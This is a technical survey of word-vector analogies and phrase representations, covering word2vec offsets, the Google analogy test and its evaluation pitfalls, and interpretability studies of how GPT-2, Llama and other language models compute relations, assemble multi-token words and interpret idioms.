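The January paper introduced a set of questions that became the standard benchmark, usually called the Google analogy test. It has 8,869 semantic questions, on five relations such as country and capital or brother and sister, and 10,675 syntactic questions, on nine relations such as "big" and "bigger". For each relation, Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. An answer counts as correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so a synonym is marked wrong.

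In their October 2013 paper, Mikolov and colleagues used the test to compare training methods on one billion words of news, with 300 numbers per vector. Two of the methods are alternatives to plain negative sampling. Hierarchical softmax arranges the vocabulary as a binary tree, so computing a probability takes a few steps down the tree instead of a sum over all words. Noise contrastive estimation resembles negative sampling but also uses the numerical probabilities of the random words.

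| Training method | Syntactic | Semantic | Total | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sampling, 5 random words | 63% | 54% | 59% | 38 |
| Negative sampling, 15 random words | 63% | 58% | 61% | 97 |
| Hierarchical softmax | 53% | 40% | 47% | 41 |
| Noise contrastive estimation | 60% | 45% | 53% | 38 |
| *With some common words deleted:* | | | | |
| Negative sampling, 5 random words | 61% | 58% | 60% | 14 |
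| Negative sampling, 15 random words | 61% | 61% | 61% | 36 |
| Hierarchical softmax | 52% | 59% | 55% | 21 |

Accuracy improved with more text and longer vectors. The best skip-gram model in the January paper, which had 1,000 numbers per vector and was trained on six billion words of news, reached 65.6%. The choice between word2vec's two versions mattered most for the semantic questions. When both were trained on the same 320 million words, skip-gram got 55% of these questions right and the continuous bag-of-words version got 24%, although continuous bag-of-words did slightly better on syntax.

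Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. The offset of a single pair therefore contains much that is specific to that pair. For example, the offset between Germany and Berlin also reflects differences unrelated to Berlin being the capital.

### Discarding the words of the question

The rule that discards the question's own words has a large effect on the scores. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested skip-gram vectors without it. The closest word was the third word of the question ("France" in the example) 93% of the time and the second word ("Berlin") 5% of the time. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed the rule when testing vectors that Google had trained on news, and accuracy on the Google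 test fell from 74% to 21%. For a variant of the method that multiplies and divides cosines instead of adding and subtracting them, accuracy fell from 75% to 47%.

The rule has also affected claims about social bias. Researchers have often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence that word vectors contain stereotypes. But the usual software can't return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer, because "doctor" is in the question. When Nissim and colleagues asked the question with "he" and "she", the standard method gave "nurse" with the rule and "doctor" without it. With "man" and "woman", removing the rule changed the answer from "gynecologist" to "doctor". Nissim and colleagues consider analogies a poor way to detect human biases in word vectors, but they don't dispute that the biases exist, which other methods have shown.

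Rogers, Drozd and Li suggested in 2017 that the third word is so often the closest match because offsets may be too short to move far from it. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so their length can't be the reason. The cause is that the offsets of different pairs point in different directions.

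A simplified case shows how closely they would have to agree. Let $a$ and $a^*$ be the vectors of Germany and Berlin, and $b$ and $b^*$ those of France and Paris. Suppose that all four have length 1 and that each country has the same cosine, $s$, with its capital. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two offsets, Paris beats France only when

$$(b+a^*-a)\cdot(b^*-b)=(1-s)(2\cos\theta-1)>0$$

The factor $1-s$ is positive, so the cosine between the offsets must exceed 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the worked example, the cosine is only 0.33. In the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues found an average of 0.30 for grammatical endings, such as plurals, and 0.20 or less for other kinds of relation. These cosines are well above those expected for random pairs of words, but too low for the arithmetic to work on its own.

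### Nearest neighbours

Once the program has discarded "France", it may choose "Paris" simply because "Paris" is close to "France". Linzen tested this by ignoring the first two words of each question and choosing the nearest neighbour of the third. This got 70% of the plurals right, since the nearest neighbour of "banana" is likely to be "bananas". Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time.

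With vectors trained on a window of five words, the full method scored 60% over the whole test, and nearest neighbours alone scored 24%. With a window of two words, the scores were 53% and 11%. The narrower window gave stronger evidence for consistent offsets, despite the lower scores, because the full method's lead over nearest neighbours was 42 percentage points rather than 36.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from city to state is consistent, the step back should work equally well, but accuracy on American cities dropped from 69% to 17%. For the capitals of well-known countries, it dropped from 90% to 53%. The average drop was 11 percentage points. Across relations, these drops had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour scores. The offset method's score therefore depends partly on how crowded the space around the answer is.

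According to Fournier and colleagues, Rogers and colleagues also found that the method does better on relations whose paired words are more similar to each other. This is only partly a flaw, because if Paris and France differ mainly in that one is the capital of the other, their vectors should otherwise be alike. But two words can also be similar without the vectors representing the relation between them.

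### Differences between relations

Accuracy on the Google test varies widely between relations, and a few relations dominate the total score. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that capitals make up 57% of the semantic questions. They built a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations and 99,200 questions. It accepts several answers where more than one is right, such as "mammal" and "canine" for "dog". Even so, GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google test scored only 28.5% on the new test.

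The researchers gave full results for vectors made by compressing a PMI table. With a window of three words, these vectors got 77% of capitals and 71% of regular plurals right, but 25% of male and female pairs such as "actor" and "actress", the relation in the famous king and queen example. Accuracy was 16% for exact synonyms, 2% for animals and their young, and 0% for animals and their shelters. GloVe did well and badly on the same relations. A typical mistake was to answer "potatoes" to "cherry is to red as potato is to what?"

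Some relations can't be a fixed step even in principle. If the same step led exactly from both Argentina and Mexico to Spanish, the two countries would have identical vectors. For the same reason, no single step can lead from every city in California to the state. As Gladkova and colleagues note, the vectors may still represent a relation that scores low, but in a form that subtraction can't retrieve.

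Fournier and colleagues proposed a better test that compares offsets directly instead of searching for a nearest word. It compares the offsets of true pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, with those of shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. Shuffled offsets may also be roughly parallel, because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another. The pairing score is the probability that two true offsets are more alike than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives average pairing scores for the four groups of relations in the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

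| Relations | Example | Cosine of true offsets, word2vec | Cosine of shuffled offsets, word2vec | Pairing score, word2vec | Pairing score, GPT-2 token embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | student, students | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Word formation | life, lifeless | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Facts about the world | Athens, Greece | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Dictionary relations | sofa, couch | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

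Word2vec clearly represents grammatical endings as consistent offsets. For facts about the world, most of the agreement between offsets remains after shuffling the word pairs, so much of it reflects the difference between two categories. For example, the vectors represent the general difference between countries and capitals better than they represent which capital belongs to which country.

### Why offsets are similar at all

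Word2vec's training never compares "king" minus "queen" with "man" minus "woman". One explanation for why these differences are similar treats words as combinations of independent attributes, such as rank (royal or common) and sex (male or female). Suppose each attribute multiplies a neighbouring word's chance of appearing by its own factor. "Throne" might be 20 times as likely as usual near a royal word, regardless of sex. "Beard" might be 3 times as likely as usual near a male word and 0.3 times as likely near a female one, regardless of rank.

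Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of such factors, so multiplying factors becomes adding terms. For any neighbour $c$, let $r(c)$, $m(c)$ and $f(c)$ be the factors for royal, male and female. Then

$$\text{PMI}(\text{king},c)-\text{PMI}(\text{queen},c)=\log\frac{r(c)\,m(c)}{r(c)\,f(c)}=\log\frac{m(c)}{f(c)}$$

The royal factor cancels, and the same calculation for "man" and "woman" gives the same result because the factor for common people cancels. "Beard" is ten times as strongly associated with "king" as with "queen", and with "man" as with "woman". If the dot products match PMI, the two offsets have the same dot product with every neighbour's output vector. The offsets must then be equal if those output vectors span the whole space.

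In 2025, Korchinski and colleagues developed a theory of word vectors along these lines, in which independent attributes govern each word. As with "coffee" and "tea", the vectors depend on how each word combines with its neighbours, so the analogy can work even if "king" and "queen" never appear together. In a 2020 experiment that supports this, Chiang and colleagues found that analogies still worked when the paired words never shared a sentence in the training text.

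Real words have more attributes than such a scheme allows. A queen is also a chess piece and a bee. Karkada and colleagues therefore treated each offset as a signal, which all the pairs of a relation share, plus noise peculiar to the pair. They took about 30 pairs for each relation, put the dot products between all their offsets in a table, and computed its eigenvalues. The ratio they used is

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{\text{largest eigenvalue}}{\text{average of the nonzero eigenvalues}}$$

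For 30 offsets of equal length, this ratio is 1 if they are all perpendicular to each other and close to 30 if they are nearly identical. In the Wikipedia vectors, one eigenvalue stood out, and the rest were distributed much as they would be for random vectors. The outlier corresponded closely to the average offset.

A few of the strongest components of $M^*$ supplied most of this shared signal. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", several of these components concerned history or change over time. Adding components raises the signal-to-noise ratio at first, then lowers it because later components bring mostly noise. Relations with a higher peak ratio tended to have higher analogy scores.

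This fits an earlier observation by Gladkova and colleagues, who varied the length of their vectors from 100 to 1,200 numbers. About half of the 40 relations benefited from the longest vectors, but 40% did not. They guessed that once the vectors include the dimensions that matter for a relation, further ones add noise. Karkada and colleagues explain that accuracy can stay high while the noise grows, because longer vectors also spread the words further apart. "Tokyo" may still be the word closest to the predicted point even though the point has moved away from it.

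### Addition inside GPT-2

In a language model, offsets between token embeddings are a poor guide to facts. Fournier and colleagues got only 1.4% of the analogies about the world right using offsets from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, compared with 20% for word2vec. GPT-2's pairing score of 0.51 is barely above chance. Yet GPT-2 can often name a country's capital when a prompt asks for it, so it must rely on its layers as well as its token embeddings.

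Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for such arithmetic in models ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. Their prompts gave one solved example and then a new case. For example, one prompt named Paris as the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. At every layer, the researchers multiplied the last token's hidden state by the unembeddings, which the model does only after its final layer. This gives the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

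In one example with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the top word was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The hidden state first represented the country and then, quite suddenly, the capital. The other models showed the same sequence, about two thirds of the way through their layers. The change usually came from the output $o$ of a feed-forward part:

$$h_{\text{Poland}}+o\approx h_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

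This has the form of word2vec's arithmetic, except that the network computes $o$ itself, whereas in word2vec a person subtracts one word's vector from another's. To find out whether $o$ stands for "capital of" or only for Warsaw, the researchers tested it on unrelated text. They gave GPT-2 Medium a repeating string such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which has nothing to do with capitals and which the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of the last few layers with the vector $o$ from the Poland prompt, the top prediction became "Beijing".

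They did the same with vectors for capitalizing a word and for forming the past tense. The expected word became the top prediction in these shares of cases:

| Relation | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city | China, Beijing | 21.3% |
| Initial capital letter | brown, Brown | 53.5% |
| Past tense | abolish, abolished | 7.8% |

Even when the expected word did not come first, it usually moved up in the ranking. The right capital rose from about tenth place to third on average. Each vector came from a single prompt, so the results show that $o$ has a general effect, but not that it performs the whole step. It had no real effect in 37% of the capital cases. The researchers suspect this is because the model only weakly associated many of the less familiar countries with their capitals. Replacing one layer's output was also not enough to rank the answer first, which suggests that several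 layers each contribute part of the step.

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the transfer worked well for capital letters but only weakly for the other two relations. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-J solves those tasks in a less general way or whether they had replaced the wrong layers.

Like word2vec's offsets, the mechanism also seems to be limited to one-to-one relations. In six further tasks, the researchers found no sign of it in GPT-2 Medium for relations that aren't one-to-one. The model named a country's official language correctly 71% of the time and a person's nationality 73% of the time, but the country or person did not first rise to the top of the predictions. For noun plurals, which are one-to-one, the pattern appeared only some of the time. The model must therefore have other ways to retrieve a relation, including in some tasks where it is quite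 accurate.

### From a fixed step to a linear map

A matrix can represent relations that a fixed step can't. *Linearity of relation decoding in transformer language models*, a 2023 paper by Hernandez and colleagues, approximates the model's computation for a relation by

$$h_{\text{answer}}\approx W\,h_{\text{subject}}+b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector, both the same for all subjects of the relation. As *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) summarizes the result, such a map is often a good approximation in large language models. Word2vec's arithmetic is the special case in which $W$ leaves the vector unchanged and $b$ is the offset.

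With the matrix, Argentina and Mexico can have different vectors and still both map to Spanish. Suppose their hidden states are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate represents what Spanish-speaking countries share and the second represents the rest. A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero turns both into (3, 0), and adding $b$ then takes both to Spanish.

Such a map describes how the answer depends on the subject. The model may reach the answer through several layers of attention and feed-forward computation, with no single step that multiplies by $W$. Merullo and colleagues' evidence is narrower but bears more directly on the mechanism, because they changed particular parts of the network and observed the effect on its predictions.

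Offsets between hidden states can also be clearer in part of the space than in the whole. In 2025, Feucht and colleagues did vector arithmetic separately in two subspaces of a language model's hidden states. The concept subspace mainly represents a word's meaning, and the token subspace mainly represents its written form. Country–capital analogies belong to the concept subspace, and pairs such as "code" and "coding" to the token subspace. A hidden state represents both kinds of information at once, so comparing whole hidden states can miss a regularity in one of them.

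### People and models on 846 analogies

The idea that analogies are parallelograms comes from psychology. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that people complete an analogy by finding the point $D=B-A+C$, which forms a parallelogram with $A$, $B$ and $C$. In 2020, Peterson and colleagues collected people's answers to 846 analogy problems and found that a simpler rule, giving a word similar to $C$, predicted the answers better overall.

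In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma-3-27B. Each model produced 40 answers per problem. They then asked 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies from 1 to 7 on how well the second pair matched the relation in the first.

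Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people did, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models gave "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. But people's answers included many weak ones. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer to each problem, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse.

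The researchers measured how closely an answer fits a parallelogram by taking the cosine between $B-A$ and $D-C$ in GloVe vectors. The models' advantage in the ratings was larger when their answers fitted better compared with people's. Similarity to $C$ predicted the full range of answers better than the parallelogram did, but it did not explain the models' advantage. Less common words also received higher ratings, but this did not explain the parallelogram's effect.

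These results concern the answers and people's ratings of them, measured in the space of a separate word-vector model, so they don't show that language models find answers by completing parallelograms. Liu and colleagues looked for parallelograms in the hidden states of the four models with public weights, at every fourth layer. How well the hidden states fitted a parallelogram predicted people's ratings only weakly, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence that the models represent analogies this way.

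That doesn't contradict the experiments on GPT-2. A model could add a "capital of" vector at the last token of a prompt even if the hidden states of an analogy's four words don't form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues measured the positions of words and did not intervene in the computation. They cite two studies from 2023 that found a relation inside language models in another form, a "function vector" extracted from the model's activations on a prompt with a few solved examples.

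### How the relation is chosen

In word2vec, the experimenter does the arithmetic after training and chooses the relation by choosing the example pair. The offset from "Germany" to "Berlin" is different from the offset from "Germany" to "German", and the vector for "France" doesn't determine which one to add.

A language model uses the prompt to select and apply the relation. The word "Poland" can lead to "Warsaw" or to "Polish", depending on the question. The prompt also affects which parts of the network produce the answer. When Merullo and colleagues added a sentence stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, GPT-2 Medium no longer went through the stage at which "Poland" was the top word. It could copy the answer from the text, mainly using attention.

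In another of their tasks, a single capital letter in the prompt changed what the model had to do. The prompt described some coloured objects and asked for the colour of one, after a solved example whose answer was either "silver" or "Silver". With the lowercase example, the model only had to copy "brown" from the prompt, but with the capitalised one it had to turn "brown" into "Brown". The researchers removed 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward parts, which hold 39 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 17% when copying was enough, and by 73%, to 1%, when the answer needed a capital letter.

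## Two-word concepts such as Air Canada

Air Canada is an airline, but neither "air" nor "Canada" means an airline. In their October 2013 paper, Mikolov and colleagues gave this as an example of a weakness of word vectors, since the meanings of the two words don't combine easily into the meaning of the name. Similarly, the *Boston Globe* is a newspaper, not a kind of globe. Word2vec can treat such a name as a single word or add the vectors of the separate words. A language model builds a representation of the name in its layers from the tokens in the text.

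### Joining words before training

The simplest remedy is to replace every "Air Canada" in the training text with a single vocabulary item, called a phrase token. Skip-gram then learns a vector for it from the neighbouring words, as it does for any other word. This vector doesn't depend on the vectors of "air" and "Canada", although all three may share some neighbouring words.

Making a token of every sequence of words would take too much memory, so the program has to choose. Mikolov and colleagues looked for words that often appear together but seldom in other contexts. They gave each pair of adjacent words the score

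$$\text{score}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\text{count}(w_iw_j)-\delta}{\text{count}(w_i)\times\text{count}(w_j)}$$

where $\text{count}(w_iw_j)$ is the number of times $w_j$ directly follows $w_i$, and $\delta$ is a fixed discount. The program joins the pairs that score above a chosen threshold. Here is the calculation for two pairs, with invented counts from a text of one billion words and $\delta=100$:

| | "Air Canada" | "this is" |
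|---|---|---|
| Count of the first word | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Count of the second word | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Count of the pair | 8,000 | 300,000 |
| Count of the pair expected by chance | 20 | 40,000 |
| Score × 1 billion | 395 | 7.5 |

"This is" occurs far more often, but "Air Canada" scores about 53 times as high. Multiplying the score by the length of the text, as in the last row, gives the pair's discounted count divided by the count expected by chance. Without the discount, the logarithm of this ratio would be the pointwise mutual information of the two adjacent words. Phrase detection therefore relies on much the same statistic as the word vectors do.

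The discount prevents rare words that appear together by chance from being counted as phrases. Without it, two rare words that appeared side by side once could score far above "Air Canada", just as they would have a very high PMI. Subtracting 100 from the pair's count makes its score negative.

Each pass joins items only in pairs, so Mikolov and colleagues formed longer phrases by running two to four passes and lowering the threshold each time. One pass can join "New" and "York", and the next can join "New York" and "Times".

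### The phrase analogy test

Mikolov and colleagues tested the phrase vectors with 3,218 analogies about newspapers, ice hockey teams, basketball teams, airlines and company executives. One question is "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?", and the answer is "Toronto Maple Leafs". These are the results for vectors of 300 numbers, trained on about one billion words of news:

| Training method | All words kept | Some common words deleted |
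|---|---|---|
| Negative sampling, 5 random words | 24% | 27% |
| Negative sampling, 15 random words | 27% | 42% |
| Hierarchical softmax | 19% | 47% |

Hierarchical softmax went from the worst method to the best once the program deleted some of the common words. The researchers then used this method to train a larger model on 33 billion words, with 1,000 numbers per vector and the whole sentence as the window. This model got 72% right. With 6 billion words, accuracy was 66%, so more text helped. But the extra text doesn't explain the whole rise from 47% to 72%, because the vectors and the window also grew.

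A phrase is rarer than the words in it, so there are fewer examples for training its vector. The nearest neighbours of some infrequent phrases depended heavily on the training method. For Alan Bean, an astronaut who walked on the Moon, hierarchical softmax gave "moonwalker", while negative sampling gave "Rebbeca Naomi". For "Vasco de Gama", hierarchical softmax gave "Italian explorer", although he was Portuguese, and negative sampling gave "Lingsugur", a town in India.

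### Adding two vectors

The other approach is to add the vectors of two words. Mikolov and colleagues explained why this can work. For any neighbour $c$ and any two words $a$ and $b$,

$$\exp\big(v'_c\cdot(v_a+v_b)\big)=\exp(v'_c\cdot v_a)\,\exp(v'_c\cdot v_b)$$

In the skip-gram softmax, the two factors on the right are proportional to the probabilities of finding $c$ near $a$ and near $b$. Adding the vectors therefore multiplies the probabilities. The product is large only if neither probability is small, so the sum acts like the word "and": it favours neighbours that suit both words. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

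| Neighbour | Near "Russian" | Near "river" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremlin | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| boat | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
| Caspian | 1% | 0.8% | 0.008% |

"Caspian" has the largest product, although it isn't the most likely neighbour of either word. The Volga flows into the Caspian Sea, so the phrase token "Volga River" probably has "Caspian" as a neighbour. The vector for "Volga River" should therefore be close to the sum of the two words' vectors.

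Mikolov and colleagues listed the four tokens closest to each of five sums, in order and with the spelling of the training text:

| Sum | Closest tokens |
|---|---|
| Czech + currency | koruna, Check crown, Polish zolty, CTK |
| Vietnam + capital | Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City, Viet Nam, Vietnamese |
| German + airlines | airline Lufthansa, carrier Lufthansa, flag carrier Lufthansa, Lufthansa |
| Russian + river | Moscow, Volga River, upriver, Russia |
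| French + actress | Juliette Binoche, Vanessa Paradis, Charlotte Gainsbourg, Cecile De |

Four of the five sums have a sensible answer in first place, but for "Russian" plus "river" the closest token is "Moscow", ahead of "Volga River". The sum only favours tokens that occur near the right words, and doesn't restrict the answer to rivers. These are five chosen examples, with no accuracy figure for a larger set. They also depend on phrase detection, because the program had to join "Volga River" and "Juliette Binoche" into single tokens before either could appear in the list.

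### New phrases, word order and idioms

Phrase tokens and sums of word vectors don't handle every phrase well. A phrase has its own vector only if the program joined its words into one token before training. The name of a company founded later can only be represented by the sum of its words' vectors, which helps little if the name's meaning doesn't follow from those words.

Addition also ignores word order. "Law school" and "school law" have the same sum, although one is a place and the other a branch of law. Apidianaki (2023), in *From Word Types to Tokens and Back*, uses this pair to illustrate what goes wrong when a method ignores syntax. Phrase tokens can separate the two, but only if the program has joined the words of each phrase into one token.

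A phrase token has only one vector, like any other word2vec token. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the vector for "gold mine" combines the literal meaning with the figurative one, an easy way to make money.

### Names and split words in a language model

The usual method of choosing a language model's tokens keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, sometimes in odd places. Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four.

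The model has to combine these pieces into a word or name, and it can finish only at the last token because a hidden state can't depend on later text. At "Space", the name could still become "Space Needle" or "Space Station". Earlier studies had found that models gather facts about a name at its last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the hidden state there still contains the individual tokens. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and nearby ones from hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

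For most tokens, the probes could still do this after the early layers. But their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", and at the last token of a word made of several tokens. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole, as if "Star Wars" were an item in an unwritten vocabulary.

This evidence is indirect, because a probe's failure to recover a token doesn't show what has replaced it. Feucht and colleagues also tried to list the models' implicit vocabulary by searching 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences with strong erasure. They found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, and 45% of these were multi-token words or names. But the search missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, although others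 were plausible units, such as "gold medalists".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked directly for a representation of the whole word. They took the hidden state at a word's last token, such as "appiness" in "un", "h", "appiness", and inserted it into a new prompt that asked Llama2-7B to repeat the word. This one vector replaced all of the word's tokens. The model wrote out the complete word 64% of the time when the vector came from around the fifth to seventh of its 32 layers. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer, so some words may have no such single-vector representation.

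They also found that in the first two or three layers, the last token of a word attended much more to the word's earlier tokens than a whole word did to the word before it. The feed-forward parts then added vectors that resembled the complete word. Removing these vectors, which came from about 5% of the layers, reduced the rate at which the complete word appeared in the hidden state from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of vectors at random had little effect.

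The removals also affected what the model could do with a word. Kaplan and colleagues split country names into two tokens and asked the model for the countries' capitals. Accuracy was 88% before any removals, 74% after random removals and 41% after they removed the additions that represented the country.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the process more precisely by splitting words that normally have their own token and comparing the result with the hidden state for the intact word. In Llama2-7B, "po" and "or" produced a late hidden state with a cosine of 0.91 to that of "poor", while "err" and "or" reached only 0.48 with "error". How well the states match affects what the model writes next. After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft", apparently taking the "d" as the start of a new word.

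They then copied the output of one part of the network from a successful case into an unsuccessful one with the same last token, for example from "poor" into "error". Copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap between the hidden state's original match with "poor" and the match in the successful case. In pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in the earlier token, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found these two stages in all twelve models they tested. The stages were spread over one to ten layers, depending mainly on how the model represents word positions.

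The two studies differ on how the feed-forward part does this. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled up the second layer's feed-forward output from zero to normal strength, and the match with the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that looking up a stored entry would have produced a jump. The "lexicon" may therefore accurately describe which words a model can assemble, but not how it assembles them.

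It is also unclear how far these results apply to "Air Canada". Busigin and Pinter's method needs an intact word for comparison, which excludes most names. In a control experiment with ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. "Air Canada" is made of two ordinary words but works as one name, so it could resemble either case. Feucht and colleagues' results on names suggest it is closer to the split words.

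Kaplan and colleagues used the assembled vectors to add whole words to a trained model's vocabulary. This is similar to making phrase tokens, except that the words are chosen after the main training. They fitted two small matrices to adapt the new entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy fell slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9%. Across three collections of text, the model processed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens.

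### Noun compounds

Noun compounds range from "birth rate", whose meaning follows from its words, to "silver bullet", whose meaning doesn't. Researchers ask people to rate how well each compound's meaning follows from its parts, then check whether a model's vectors predict the ratings. If the model treats the compound as a single token, they can compare its vector with those of its parts. A low similarity suggests an idiomatic meaning.

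Word vectors did well on this task. The survey *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024) reports correlations of 0.73 with people's ratings for English and 0.60 for Portuguese. An early attempt with transformers reached only 0.37 and 0.26, but a later study of BERT reached 0.71 by using early layers and comparing compounds with the sentences around them. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from how researchers extracted the vectors. Word vectors also had the advantage of a dedicated vector for each compound, which BERT lacked.

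Other comparisons favour transformers. In 2019, Shwartz and Dagan trained classifiers on both kinds of vector for several tasks involving phrases, and the classifiers using contextual vectors consistently did better. They were 80% to 90% accurate at telling literal from non-literal uses, but about 30 points less accurate at identifying an unstated relation, such as that olive oil is made from olives while baby oil is for babies.

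Transformers can take word order into account, but their phrase vectors don't always reflect it well. According to Miletić and Schulte im Walde, Yu and Ettinger found in 2020 that the similarities between transformers' phrase vectors correlated at about 0.6 with people's ratings. The models relied heavily on shared words, and the correlation dropped to about 0.2 for pairs with the same words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law".

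He, Garcia and colleagues found a similar weakness with idiomatic compounds. If a model represents "eager beaver" correctly, replacing it in a sentence with "hardworking person" should change the vector less than replacing it with "impatient rodent". They tested such substitutions in 32,200 English and Portuguese sentences and concluded that neither static nor contextual models yet represent idiomatic meanings accurately.

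Word vectors remain competitive where there is little text to train on. In *Losing My Composure*, Jenkins, Schulz and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for 23 German and 26 English compounds as used in different decades. They trained about 100 word-vector models and about 100 contextual models on historical texts, then compared the models' estimates with the ratings. The two types did about equally well. Even the best-covered decades of the German collection had only 10 to 17 million words, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on trillions.

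Addition still works surprisingly well. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, often for search. For each of 8,956 compounds, they added the vectors of its two parts, such as "book" and "store", and compared the sum with the model's vector for the compound.

| Embedding model | Average cosine, simple addition | Average cosine, fitted linear formula |
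|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.93 |

BERT has the highest cosines, but these are less meaningful because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar to each other. For the other three models, the sums were clearly closer to the right compound than random compounds were to each other.

Addition worked equally well for 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues inferred that the ability comes from the models' architecture rather than their training, but all the models were trained, so the experiment shows only that the ability extends to new compounds. A high average similarity is also not always desirable. Closeness to the sum makes sense for "bookstore", but a "ladybird" is a beetle, so its vector should not be too close to "lady" plus "bird".

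### Idioms

An idiom such as "kick the bucket" has a literal and a figurative meaning. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama3.2-1B handles both. One prompt was "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation such as "old" or "sick" fits the figurative meaning, and "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one. For each of 245 idioms, the researchers chose 20 continuations for each meaning and added up the model's probabilities for each set.

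They then disabled one part of the network at a time by replacing its output at the idiom's tokens with its average output over all the idioms. Disabling attention in the second layer lowered the probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. Doing the same in later layers had almost no effect. The model therefore retrieves the figurative meaning early, at about the depth where it assembles split words.

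The literal meaning remains available. From the middle layers on, the hidden state at the word after the idiom, here "because", favours the figurative meaning, while a more direct path carries the literal meaning to the final prediction. If an earlier sentence makes the meaning clear, the model uses it from the first layer. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2-2B, which processes figurative meanings in its first six layers and keeps both meanings available until the context makes clear which one is meant.

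Larger models can identify what idioms mean but often fail to recognize when the words are meant literally. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages other than English. The models chose each idiom's meaning from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares Chinese, Japanese and Russian, which have plenty of training text, with twelve languages and dialects that have little, such as Yoruba and Kazakh.

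| Model | Languages | Idiom alone | Figurative context | Literal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Much text | 97.8% | 97.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Little text | 84.0% | 86.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Much text | 98.8% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Little text | 92.5% | 94.8% | 52.9% |

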